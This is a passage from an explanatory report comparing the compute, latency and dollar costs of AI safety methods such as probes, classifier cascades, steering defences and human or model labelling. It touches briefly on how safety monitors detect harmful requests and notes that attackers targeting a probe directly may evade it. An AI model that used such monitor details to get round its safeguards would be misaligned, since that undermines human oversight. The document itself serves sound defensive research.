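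The third probe appends a question about whether the text is harmful, and the protected model has to process that question. The question has a fixed length, so its percentage overhead is higher for shorter prompts. If it adds 3% to a typical prompt, it adds about 30% to one a tenth as long.

Cunningham and colleagues tested only on fixed prompts, including some that attackers had written against other classifiers. An attacker who targets a probe directly may do better. This is less of a concern for the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose probe was in place during more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

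In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested designs between a linear probe and a full classifier. Their adapters are small networks that run beside the protected model and read its activations without changing them. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the last column, the "harmful" examples are summaries with factual errors.

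| Monitor | Extra FLOPs | AUC, unsafe prompts | AUC, faulty summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 25-million-parameter classifier | Under 1% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.00% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Adapter with narrow layers | 0.18% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Small side network | 0.77% | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter classifier | 100% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The 0.00% is rounded from 7,168 FLOPs, compared with the protected model's 7.2 trillion for a 500-token text. The side network matches or beats the full-size classifier here, but with Mistral and Gemma models, the full-size classifier was slightly better than every adapter. The linear probe's AUC on faulty summaries also fell to 0.62 with Mistral, so how much a probe can detect at this overhead depends on the model it reads.

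The largest overhead among the adapters whose FLOPs Krishna and colleagues list is 6.28%, for a copy of the protected model's last two layers that they trained to give safer answers. They paired this copy with a detector that switches it on only for unsafe prompts, did the same with a smaller adapter, and compared both combinations with fine-tuning the model itself.

| Method | Inference overhead | Harmfulness of answers (lower is safer) | Quality of ordinary answers |
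|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.58 | 7.07 |
| Fine-tuning | None | 0.04 | 6.37 |
| Small adapter with detector | Under 2% | 0.04 | 6.89 |
| Copied layers with detector | Under 8% | 0.11 | 7.07 |

Of the ways to make the model safer, fine-tuning adds the least inference overhead, but it lowers the quality of ordinary answers the most, a loss Leike calls the performance tax. An overhead percentage counts only compute, so it favours methods that reduce quality instead of adding compute.

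### How much traffic a cascade escalates

The average cost of a cascade depends on the traffic it receives. If the first stage has an overhead of $c_1$, the second stage would have an overhead of $c_2$ if it read everything, and the first stage escalates a fraction $f$ of the traffic, the total overhead is

$$c_1 + f c_2 .$$

Cunningham and colleagues calculate $f$ from harmless traffic, because they assume that harmful requests are a negligible share of the total.

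Suppose the second stage would add 12% on its own, and the first stage is a third as large and so adds 4%. The table compares this cascade with one whose first stage is a probe, counting the probe as adding nothing.

| Traffic escalated | Small classifier first | Probe first | Second stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 80% | 13.6% | 9.6% | 12% |

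When the small classifier escalates 10% of the traffic, it accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, the same share as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. If it escalates more than two thirds, the cascade uses more compute than the second stage alone. A single classifier with a 6% overhead would use more compute than the cascade at 10% escalation and less at 50%, so the ranking can reverse even when the unit stays the same.

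An overhead measured on general traffic may be too low for a specialised service. In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a service for chemists would probably escalate more than 5.5% of its traffic.

The cascade's overhead also depends on the length of escalated exchanges. If they are twice as long as the others, 10% of exchanges contain 18% of the tokens, and the overhead rises from 5.2% to 6.2%. Longer exchanges might help explain why Anthropic's cascade saved less than the formula predicts. With these proportions and exchanges of equal length, a cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than its second stage alone, but the reported savings imply only about 1.8 times less.

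Google DeepMind tested a similar combination for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes cost over 10,000 times less than classifiers based on full language models. This ratio can be converted to a percentage of the protected model's cost because one of the classifiers was the protected model itself, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a special prompt. Running that classifier on every request could nearly double the cost of the service, so the probe's overhead is around 0.01%. A cascade of the probe and the Flash classifier had a slightly lower error rate than the Flash classifier alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, or roughly 2% overhead, although the error bars overlap.

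### Four ways to count SIREN

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, describe SIREN, a detector that selects informative activations from every layer of a model and passes them to a small classifier. They compared it with guard models, which are the same base models fine-tuned to write out a verdict. With Qwen3-4B, SIREN had an average F1 score of 86.7 over seven tests, and the guard averaged 83.4. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 100. SIREN had trained on the training portions of those tests, which probably helped, but it also outscored the guard on a test it hadn't trained on.

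The main text puts the guard's compute at about four times SIREN's, because SIREN needs one forward pass and the guard generates four tokens. The appendix formulas instead count only the small classifier for SIREN, assuming that the activations already exist. For the guard, they count the four verdict tokens but not the processing of the 128-token prompt. The table applies the 2N rule to the 4-billion-parameter version, where SIREN's classifier has about 14 million parameters.

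| What is counted | SIREN (billion FLOPs) | Guard (billion FLOPs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token's pass against four, without the prompt | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| Appendix formulas | 0.03 | 32 | About 1,100 |
| Full prompt, SIREN reuses the protected model's activations | 0.03 | 1,056 | About 38,000 |
| Full prompt, SIREN runs its own copy of the model | 1,024 | 1,056 | 1.03 |

The detector and its accuracy are the same in every row. If a developer wants to protect the model that SIREN reads, the ratio of about 38,000 applies. If the developer wants to protect a different model, SIREN has to run its own 4-billion-parameter model and saves almost nothing over the guard. Its overhead on a 70-billion-parameter model would then be about 6%.

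Jiao and colleagues also combined detectors on several models. The best combination used three models and raised the score from 86.7 to 87.7. Only one of the three can be the protected model. If the protected model is the 4-billion-parameter one, running the other two adds about 40% to its compute.

### When the protected model changes

The same classifier has a smaller percentage overhead on a larger model. A commenter on an online forum estimated the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 from their overhead of about 20% on the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The overhead would be 4% if Opus 4 takes five times as much compute to run, as its price suggests, or 10% if it takes only twice as much. In either case, the classifier uses the same compute and catches the same attacks.

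Measuring cost as a percentage of the protected model can reverse a ranking. An 8-billion-parameter classifier adds 11% to a 70-billion-parameter model, while a 4-billion-parameter classifier adds 15% to a 27-billion-parameter model. The first classifier has the lower percentage but does twice as much arithmetic. The ranking can't reverse when two classifiers protect the same model on the same traffic, because both costs are divided by the same number.

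Anthropic's reported drop in compute overhead from 23.7% to roughly 1% may also involve a change of protected model. The 1% is for Claude Opus 4.0, which came out after the original classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the last generation, and 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. That fits the 1% if the protected models use similar amounts of compute. If Opus 4.0 used five times as much as the earlier model, the overhead would be under 0.2%. So either Opus 4.0 doesn't use much more compute than the earlier model, or the last-generation system in the paper used more than the original classifiers.

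Ratios between safeguards avoid this problem, but they don't show how much compute a saving frees up. If the last generation adds 23.7% to the protected model's compute, the exchange classifier adds about 36%, the cascade 6.6% and the production system 0.8%. The 5.4-fold saving from the exchange classifier to the cascade then frees up 29 percentage points, while the 8-fold saving from the cascade to the production system frees up only 6.

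A model that reasons for longer also makes a classifier's overhead look smaller. If the 27-billion-parameter model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and the 4-billion-parameter classifier reads only the 1,000 tokens of prompt and answer, the overhead falls from 15% to 3%, although the classifier does the same work.

### What "nearly free" leaves out

A probe adds almost no compute, but only for someone who can read the protected model's activations. A company can do this with its own model, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model they run themselves. A customer who uses a closed model through a paid service can't, and would have to run a second model to get activations. A developer who replaces the protected model also has to train a new probe, but can keep a separate classifier.

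Inference overhead percentages also leave out the cost of training. Kramár and colleagues found that one type of probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts when they trained it only on short ones. Training it on long prompts cut this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe trained only on short prompts missed 3%. They also trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

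The side network that Krishna and colleagues tested took about 290 to 380 chip-hours of preliminary training (1.5 to 2 days on eight A100 chips), while SIREN took 6 chip-hours on the 4-billion-parameter model. How much training compute this adds per query depends on how many queries the monitor will handle.

Even small overheads add up if a developer runs many monitors. A thousand probes of the size estimated in *Constitutional Classifiers++* would add about 0.7% to the 27-billion-parameter model's arithmetic. Memory can be a tighter limit. Some probes read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations, which makes their decisions easier to interpret, but the autoencoder takes up chip memory that the server could use to store the intermediate results of users' conversations. The server may therefore handle fewer users at once.

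*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduces this problem by computing only the few features that each probe needs. With 1,000 of these probes running, a server kept 97–98% of its throughput and 99.8% of the memory available for conversations. Average accuracy over 24 tasks was 80.5%, compared with 81.7% for probes that used all 16,000 features. A FLOP percentage wouldn't show the memory saved, and it can also understate the effect on speed. For example, Krishna and colleagues' side network adds less than 1% to the arithmetic but about 5% to the running time.

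## Wall-clock time

Users notice how long a model takes to answer, not how many operations it performs. "Time" can mean at least three things when researchers compare safety methods:

- **Latency** is how long one user waits. *PackInfer* (2026) divides it into the time to the first token and the time between later tokens.
- **Throughput** is how much work a whole server completes per second, in tokens or queries.
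- **Elapsed time** is how long a developer needs to produce a safe model, including setup and training.

Servers usually process queries in batches, and the batch size affects both latency and throughput. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured both on A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Larger batches raised throughput, though by less and less, and made each user wait longer. It is therefore hard to judge either latency or throughput from a time reported without the batch size and hardware.

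### Why writing takes longer than reading

A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory to generate a token. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight is 16 GB. An A100 can move about 2 trillion bytes per second and do about 300 trillion operations per second, so fetching the weights takes 8 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds. The chip does both at once, so the total time depends on the slower one. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) calls an operation memory-bound if moving the data takes longer and compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer.

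Reading a prompt is usually compute-bound, because the model processes all the tokens in one pass and fetches the weights once. A 1,000-token prompt requires 16 TFLOP and takes about 0.05 seconds. Writing 1,000 tokens requires about the same amount of arithmetic but takes 8 seconds, 150 times as long. A classifier that reads an exchange and scores it can therefore finish much sooner than a judge that uses the same number of FLOPs to write out its reasoning.

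*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, known as the roofline model:

$$\text{operations per second} \le \min(P,\; B \times I),$$

where P is the chip's peak speed, B is the number of bytes it can move per second, and I is the number of operations the program does per byte. Writing for one user does about one operation per byte, so an A100 reaches at most 2 of its 300 TFLOP per second.

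A server can raise I by generating text for many users at once, because it fetches the weights only once per step for the whole batch. With about 150 users, fetching the weights would take as long as doing the arithmetic. But the server also keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for each user's text so far, and it must read that whole cache to generate each new token. For Llama-3-8B, the cache grows by 131 kilobytes per token. Users can't share these reads, and *SLIM* (2026) cites several studies in which they become the main bottleneck at large batch sizes.

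However, *SPAD* (2025) finds that reading becomes more memory-bound for very short prompts, such as 64 tokens, and that writing becomes more compute-bound in large batches. Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so it is mostly compute-bound, and FLOPs predict its duration fairly well. The supervised fine-tuning run of 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs from the earlier section would take about 67 minutes on one A100 running at 40% of its peak speed.

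### Four short answers or one long one

A developer can spend extra inference compute either on several answers in parallel or on a longer chain of reasoning. The table estimates the effects of each choice for Llama-3-8B on one A100, using the peak figures above. It leaves out the prompt, the scoring and any software delays. The busy server always has 64 answers in progress.

| | One answer, 1,000 tokens | Four parallel answers, 1,000 tokens each | One answer, 2,000 tokens | One answer, 4,000 tokens |
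|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFLOP per query | 16 | 65 | 33 | 68 |
| Latency on an idle server (seconds) | 8.0 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 32.5 |
| Latency on a busy server (seconds) | 10 | 10 | 24 | 66 |
| Queries per minute on a busy server | 380 | 95 | 157 | 59 |

Four parallel answers use almost the same number of FLOPs as one answer four times as long. But on an idle server, the parallel answers add only a tenth of a second to the wait, while the long answer quadruples it. A busy server completes only a quarter as many queries when it generates four parallel answers to each.

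Two methods can also rank in opposite orders on latency and throughput. Four parallel answers take less than half as long as one 2,000-token answer, but the busy server completes 95 queries per minute with the parallel answers and 157 with the longer one. A chat service might prefer the parallel answers, while a company that labels documents overnight would prefer the longer one.

These latencies are measured to the end of the answer. An ordinary chatbot shows its answer as it writes, so the user can start reading almost immediately. Best-of-4 has to finish and score all four answers before it shows anything, which raises the time to the first token from a fraction of a second to more than 8 seconds. A scorer as large as the model needs another 64 TFLOP but adds only about 0.2 seconds to this delay, because it reads the answers instead of writing them.

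The delay a classifier adds depends on whether the model has to wait for it. A 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 0.03 seconds to read a 1,000-token prompt on an A100. If the model can't start until the classifier has finished, the user waits that much longer. If the classifier runs on another chip while the model starts its answer, it may add no delay, even though it uses the same number of FLOPs.

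### How "Kinetics" counts memory access

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, asked how the best use of inference compute changes when memory access counts as a cost. They define equivalent FLOPs, or eFLOPs, as

$$\text{eFLOPs} = \text{FLOPs} + I_{\text{chip}} \times \text{bytes moved},$$

where $I_{\text{chip}}$ is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to move one byte, about 150 for an A100. They count the traffic from the key-value cache but not from the weights, because a large batch shares the weights. The measure therefore describes the cost of a query on a busy server, not how long one user waits on an idle one.

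Cache traffic grows with the square of an answer's length, since a longer answer has more tokens and each one reads a longer cache. In the example above, generating the four short answers moves 0.26 trillion bytes of cache, and generating the long one moves 1.05 trillion. The totals are 104 trillion eFLOPs for the short answers and 226 trillion for the long one, a ratio of 2.2, although their FLOPs differ by only 5%.

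Sadhukhan and colleagues applied this measure to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. When they counted only FLOPs, each model size was the best choice at some budget, and sampling repeatedly from a small model solved many problems with the fewest FLOPs. When they counted eFLOPs, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models even at accuracies below 40%. The researchers advise developers to move up to about 14 billion parameters before using longer reasoning or more samples. Doing so cut the resources needed for the same accuracy by up to a factor of three. In a second family of models, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

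Small models look worse under eFLOPs because their caches are large for their size. The 32-billion-parameter model has about 53 times as many parameters as the 0.6-billion-parameter one, but its cache for 32,000 tokens is only 2.3 times as large (8 GB compared with 3.5 GB). The paper estimates that generating 8,000 tokens with the 14-billion-parameter model takes the same resources as generating 24,000 with the 4-billion-parameter model when only parameters count (28,000 by the 2N rule), but only 9,000 when cache traffic dominates.

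This affects the earlier comparison of chains of thought for a safety monitor, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 4,000, each using 64 TFLOP. With the cache sizes of Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-8B and the A100's $I_{\text{chip}}$, the large model uses about 84 trillion eFLOPs and the small one about 226 trillion. But on an idle A100, both would take about 32 seconds, because fetching the weights takes nearly all the time.

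Sadhukhan and colleagues calculated their costs from the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip instead of timing the runs. Their tests cover mathematics and programming, not safety, and their best-of-N results assume a perfect way to recognise a correct answer. They found that small models become competitive again with sparse attention, which reads only part of the cache for each token. The 14-billion-parameter threshold therefore depends on the models and software they used. The case for counting cache traffic is stronger because it follows from how the models work.

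### Software overhead

Software can also make wall-clock time diverge from FLOPs. *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) showed that many language models ran no faster when they did less arithmetic. The CPU sends operations to the GPU one after another, and if the GPU finishes each operation before the next one arrives, it spends much of its time waiting.

Fernandez and colleagues timed BERT-Base, a small language model, on an RTX-8000 chip with texts of 128 tokens. At small batch sizes, enlarging the batch increased the arithmetic but not the running time. Making the layers wider added no time either, but adding layers did, because each new layer has its own operations to send to the chip. The Funnel Transformer did less arithmetic than BERT but ran more slowly. Changing the software helped more than reducing the arithmetic. At batch size 1, two alternatives to the standard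 PyTorch software gave average speed-ups of 34% and 71%.

The exact figures are now dated, and developers can avoid much of this overhead by recording a sequence of operations and sending them all at once. But Fernandez and colleagues expected the problem to spread to larger batches as chips got faster. The overhead matters for safety methods that add many small operations to each token, and it may help explain why Krishna and colleagues' side network slowed the model by more than its FLOPs would suggest.

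### DNAlign at two batch sizes

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts a model's internal state as the model writes, to make its answers safer. For each token, the method takes 100 small steps to improve a score from a separate network trained on human preferences. The paper compares it with RE-Control, an earlier method of the same kind, by timing 1,000 answers from Qwen-7B, but doesn't name the hardware in its account of the test.

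| Method | Batch size 1 (minutes) | Overhead | Batch size 10 (minutes) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1 | – | 10.6 | – |
| RE-Control | 71.5 | 40% | 10.6 | 0.6% |
| DNAlign | 123.7 | 142% | 12.4 | 18% |

DNAlign more than doubles the running time at batch size 1, which would be a serious drawback for an assistant on someone's own computer. At batch size 10, it adds less than two minutes to the whole test, and Dang and colleagues conclude that it is practical to deploy. It also had the highest average safety and helpfulness score of the three, 0.94 compared with 0.72 for RE-Control.

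DNAlign's overhead falls from 142% for single answers to 18% for batches of ten, partly because users of the original model wait longer when answers are batched. With the original model, the total time divided by the number of batches is 3.1 seconds for a single answer and 6.3 seconds for a batch of ten. With DNAlign, it is 7.4 and 7.5 seconds, so users wait about as long in both settings.

DNAlign's extra time falls by a factor of 38, from 72.7 minutes to 1.9, but the number of batches falls only by a factor of ten. Even if the extra work took no longer for a batch of ten answers than for one answer, about 7.3 minutes should remain. Differences in answer length or start-up time might explain the rest of the drop, and repeated runs would help to show whether the 18% is reliable.

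Dang and colleagues attribute the extra time to the part of the method that protects the model's general knowledge, but they report that this part's precomputed matrix accounts for under 0.1% of the running time. The 100 steps per token are a more likely cause. An answer of 200 tokens, the limit in their tests, would need 20,000 steps, so the extra 4.4 seconds per answer at batch size 1 would come to about 0.2 milliseconds per step. Software overhead could easily take up much of such a short step.

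### Setup time for steering methods

Some methods save time on each query by doing more work before deployment. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compares defences for models that accept images, in which an attacker can hide a harmful request. Several of the defences use steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it runs. The paper's own method, MoRAS, has the model describe the image in a sentence, estimates the risk from the first three tokens of a trial answer, and steers towards a refusal in proportion to that risk.

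The paper reports setup time for LLaVA-1.5-7B on one Nvidia H200. The attack success rates are averages over the paper's five attack tests, and the undefended model's average is 48%.

| Method | Setup (minutes) | Attack success (%) | Extra work on each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA | None | 22 | Adjusts the output probabilities for every token |
| ECSO | None | 25 | Checks the finished answer and rewrites it if necessary |
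| AutoSteer | 36 | 28 | Adjusts the output probabilities for every token |
| ASTRA | 472 | 29 | Removes harmful components from the activations |
| MoRAS | 1.4 | 7 | Describes the image and tests three tokens |

ASTRA had the highest throughput of these defences but took almost eight hours to set up, nearly all of it spent generating 16 adversarial images. CoCA and ECSO needed no setup but had low throughput. ASTRA therefore ranks above CoCA and ECSO on throughput but below them on setup time.

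Park and colleagues report that MoRAS needs 126.6 times less setup time than earlier methods. Their table shows that it needs about 26 times less than AutoSteer and 350 times less than ASTRA, so the reported figure is probably based on an average that ASTRA dominates. The setup times also leave out most of the tuning. ASTRA needs a suitable layer and steering strength for each model, and Park and colleagues tried four layers and a range of strengths on most of the models they tested. They also ran a search to choose two settings for MoRAS.

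Throughput in tokens per second can mislead when a defence changes answer length. On one set of harmful requests, the undefended model wrote 199 tokens on average. MoRAS wrote about 157, including the image description and the trial tokens, because refusals are short. It could finish a harmful query sooner even while writing fewer tokens per second. Harmless queries wouldn't get this benefit, because the model still has to write a full answer.

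### How to make training look faster

Training time is easy to reduce without improving the method. Many training programs take smaller steps towards the end of a run, and much of the final improvement comes in that phase. A run planned to last two hours may therefore beat a ten-hour run stopped after two. A paper that compares a finished short run of its own method with an unfinished run of a rival gives its own method an advantage. For a fair comparison, the rival also needs a two-hour schedule.

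A tuned recipe can have the same effect. Suppose method A takes ten hours with its original recipe, and a new method B takes four hours with larger batches, lower numerical precision and a better step size. If the same changes would cut A's time to three hours, B is the slower method. The reported time can also leave out the search for good settings, especially if the researchers ran it on many chips at once.

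A shortened schedule may also weaken a model's safety by too little for a small test to detect. When Coalson and Hong reduced the data for fail-closed training, attack success on Gemma rose by about one percentage point, or less than half a prompt in a 40-prompt test. Dehghani and colleagues warned that the choice of target quality also matters.

Researchers can prevent most of these problems by running both methods on the same hardware, tuning them equally, and reporting the time to reach several levels of safety. They should also report the number of chips, because the 67-minute fine-tuning run would take a little over eight minutes on eight A100s if the work divided perfectly, while using the same number of FLOPs.

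### When time is the right unit

In an interactive product, latency limits which methods a developer can use. With the A100 figures above, a ten-second limit on an otherwise idle server allows either one answer of about 1,200 tokens or about 60 parallel answers of 1,000 tokens each. The parallel answers use about 50 times as many FLOPs. A comparison at equal FLOPs would rule them out, even though a developer with spare chips could use them without making anyone wait longer.

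Elapsed time is the right unit when a developer has a deadline. Suppose a company discovers a new jailbreak in the evening and needs a defence by morning. ASTRA's setup would take most of the night on one H200, before any tuning, while MoRAS would be ready in minutes. The company would also need time to test either defence. Leike's time-to-deployment tax includes that testing, but setup time measured on a chip does not.

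More chips reduce wall-clock time only if the work can run in parallel. A company can split a dataset among many chips and filter the parts at the same time. But each round of fail-closed training depends on the earlier ones, so the rounds must run in sequence, even if more chips speed up each one. Two methods with equal FLOPs can therefore have very different minimum times, even with unlimited hardware.

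## Money

Money is the only common unit that can combine compute, human labels, staff time and purchased model calls in one total. A comparison in FLOPs, tokens or samples leaves out the cost of a specialist's judgement, and an hour of a specialist's time can't sensibly be added to an hour of a chip's time.

The table gives the cost of the earlier example's 10,000 judgements on 1,000-token texts when they are made by people, by a 70-billion-parameter model on rented chips, or by a commercial model. It also gives the cost of the supervised fine-tuning run that took 67 minutes on one A100. The assumed rates are $2 an hour for an A100 and $100 an hour for an engineer, who is assumed to spend a week on the project. These are round numbers for illustration, but the prices of the judgements come from sources discussed below.

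| | People judge | Model on rented chips judges | Expensive commercial model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judgements | $3,000–6,700 | $6 | $210 |
| Training run | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Engineer, 40 hours | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $7,000–10,700 | $4,000 | $4,200 |

Human judges use the fewest FLOPs but cost the most money. Human judgement costs about two or three times as much as the model on rented chips if the total includes the engineer, and several hundred times as much if it doesn't. *Distill or Annotate?* (2023), an early comparison of human labels and rented chips under the same dollar budget, left out engineers' salaries because it treated them as a fixed cost. That is reasonable if both methods need the same amount of staff time, but if one takes longer to build, it omits part of Leike's development tax.

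### What a label costs

Few companies publish what they pay for human preference labels, where a person picks the better of two answers. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog by jmamath, gives a range of $0.30 to $0.67 per pair but cites only "industry estimates", so the range is a rough guide at best.

Prices are better documented for simpler labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a label for hate speech in a TikTok comment cost $0.083 from a person and $0.001 from GPT-5.2. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41, or about $0.55, for an example labelled by three crowdworkers. It estimates that labelling an example would cost at most $0.0025 with a model on the researchers' own hardware and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. The price of a model's label can therefore vary by a factor of more than 100, depending on the model.

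The price of human labour also varies widely. The people who labelled the TikTok comments earned about $12 an hour, while an oncologist can charge up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026).

The price per label also depends on which labels are counted. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at working out whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and local students cost $68.75. But the researchers discarded the work of many crowdworkers after paying for it, so 100 usable examples from the crowd cost $93.33, more than the students' price. Per 100 correct examples, crowdworkers are cheaper again, at $59.82 compared with $85.13 for students. The $59.82 must be based on the $40.98 price, so it leaves out the cost of the discarded work.

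Labels can cost far more than the compute used to train on them. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang examine SkyRL-SQL, a model trained by reinforcement learning to turn questions into database queries. They put the compute at $360 and estimate that the 600 expert annotations cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much. The price of $100 per annotation is their guess, but even at $10 the labels would cost 17 times as much as the compute. Their compute figure covers only the final training run, so including failed runs and experiments would narrow the gap.

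A large difference in FLOPs can make too small a difference in money to matter. In the earlier section's illustration, adversarial training on 500 specialist examples took nearly eight times as much compute as ordinary training. The extra compute costs about 20 cents per epoch at $2 per A100-hour, while the examples cost $50,000 at $100 each.

A method that needs fewer labels can save money even if it saves no compute. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses 500 human labels and a probe that supplies the rest for HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. In 250 comparisons, four annotators preferred the resulting model 76.2% of the time over one trained on 50,000 original labels. At $0.30 to $0.67 per human label, using the probe would save roughly $15,000 to $33,000. This result is for a training method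 called IPO. DPO, a common alternative, was more sensitive to errors in the probe's labels.

Labels can make up most of the cost of one fine-tuning run but only a small part of a company's budget. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that AI developers pay outside vendors about $7 billion a year for data. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI.

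Older comparisons of human and model-made data are now mainly of historical interest because prices have changed so much. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022), which studied instruction following in general rather than safety, found that on one test a model trained on machine-written examples did worse than one trained on human-curated examples when the datasets were the same size, but better when they cost the same. A machine-written example then cost $0.01 to $0.02, and the researchers assumed $0.50 for a human one, so a dollar bought 25 to 50 times as many machine-written examples. Developers now use both kinds of data, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the balance in the latest models is unknown.

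### How a dollar figure is made

Someone who runs a method on their own or rented hardware multiplies the chip-hours by the price of an hour. Someone who buys model calls multiplies the tokens by the provider's list prices:

$$\text{dollars} = P_{\text{in}} T_{\text{in}} + P_{\text{cache}} T_{\text{cache}} + P_{\text{out}} T_{\text{out}} .$$

Here $T_{\text{in}}$ is the number of fresh input tokens, $T_{\text{cache}}$ the number of cached input tokens, $T_{\text{out}}$ the number of output tokens, and each P the matching price per token. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for professional work, calculates costs this way and counts hidden reasoning as output. It excludes runs that ended in a technical error, although a customer would normally pay for those runs' tokens.

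The same amount of computation can cost two groups different amounts, depending on what they pay per chip-hour and how fast they run their chips. Suppose a laboratory pays $1 per hour for A100s it owns and runs them at 40% of their peak speed, while an outside researcher rents them for $2 per hour and reaches 20%. For 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the laboratory pays $2.30 and the researcher pays $9.30. If human labels cost them both the same, a method that replaces labels with compute saves the laboratory more.

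List prices are further removed from the cost of running a model because they include the provider's margin. They may also be higher than what customers pay. Zhu (2026), a different Zhu from Kang's co-author, points out in *The Price of Intelligence* that batch rates, committed-use discounts and enterprise agreements can all lower the bill by amounts that public records don't show. At its release, one model in the study had a discounted launch price from the developer, another price recorded by an aggregator, and a third from resellers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* gives no dollar figure for its model-made labels, on the grounds that the price of a call isn't the true cost of the resources behind it.

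A laboratory estimating the cost of running a safeguard on its own servers should use its internal costs, while a customer adding a safeguard to a purchased model should use the invoice price. Their rankings of the same methods can differ without either being wrong.

### Equal tokens at different prices

Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, partly because generating a token occupies a chip for longer than reading one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of running coding agents on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, at list prices and low reasoning effort.

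| | Share of tokens | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

Dividing the shares shows that a fresh input token costs about ten times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs about five times as much as a fresh input token.

The table compares two safety methods that each use 5,000 tokens per query on the same model. By the 2N rule, their FLOPs are about equal. In the first method, a judge reads a 4,000-token safety policy and a 500-token exchange, then writes a 500-token verdict. In the second, the model reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The table uses Kimi K3's price ratios and assumes $1 per million fresh input tokens.

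| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price per 1,000 queries | With the policy cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4,500 | 500 | $7.00 | $3.40 |
| Longer reasoning | 1,000 | 4,000 | $21.00 | $21.00 |

The reasoning method costs three times as much as the judge, or six times as much if the provider caches the policy. If the judge read 11,500 tokens, none of them cached, it would use 2.4 times as many tokens as the reasoning method but still cost less, at $14 per 1,000 queries.

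That last ranking depends on the ratio of output price to input price per token. The judge reads 10,500 more tokens and writes 3,500 fewer, so the two methods cost the same at a ratio of 3, and the judge costs more below that. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves more generally that the order of two tasks by token cost can depend on this ratio. The ratio is about 5 for Kimi K3 and 8 for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose list prices are $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. In the opening example, GPT-5.2 Pro made 10,000 judgements for $210 because it only read the texts and gave a very short verdict. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the bill would be about $1,890.

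### How fast prices change

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how the price of a fixed level of ability changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price, then estimated the trend among models that offered the best value at the time. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 per year on science questions and about 12 on mathematics. The paper summarises the overall decline as a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The estimate for programming was similar, but it uses only 13 data points and is also compatible with a price increase.

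Over the same period, the price of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much as before. A developer who needs a safety judge as good as last year's can expect to pay less, while one who always uses the strongest model may pay more.

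The estimated fall in price depends heavily on whether researchers count tokens or tasks. Epoch AI earlier found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimate partly to counting the whole cost of a test, because newer models often write more tokens to solve the same problem.

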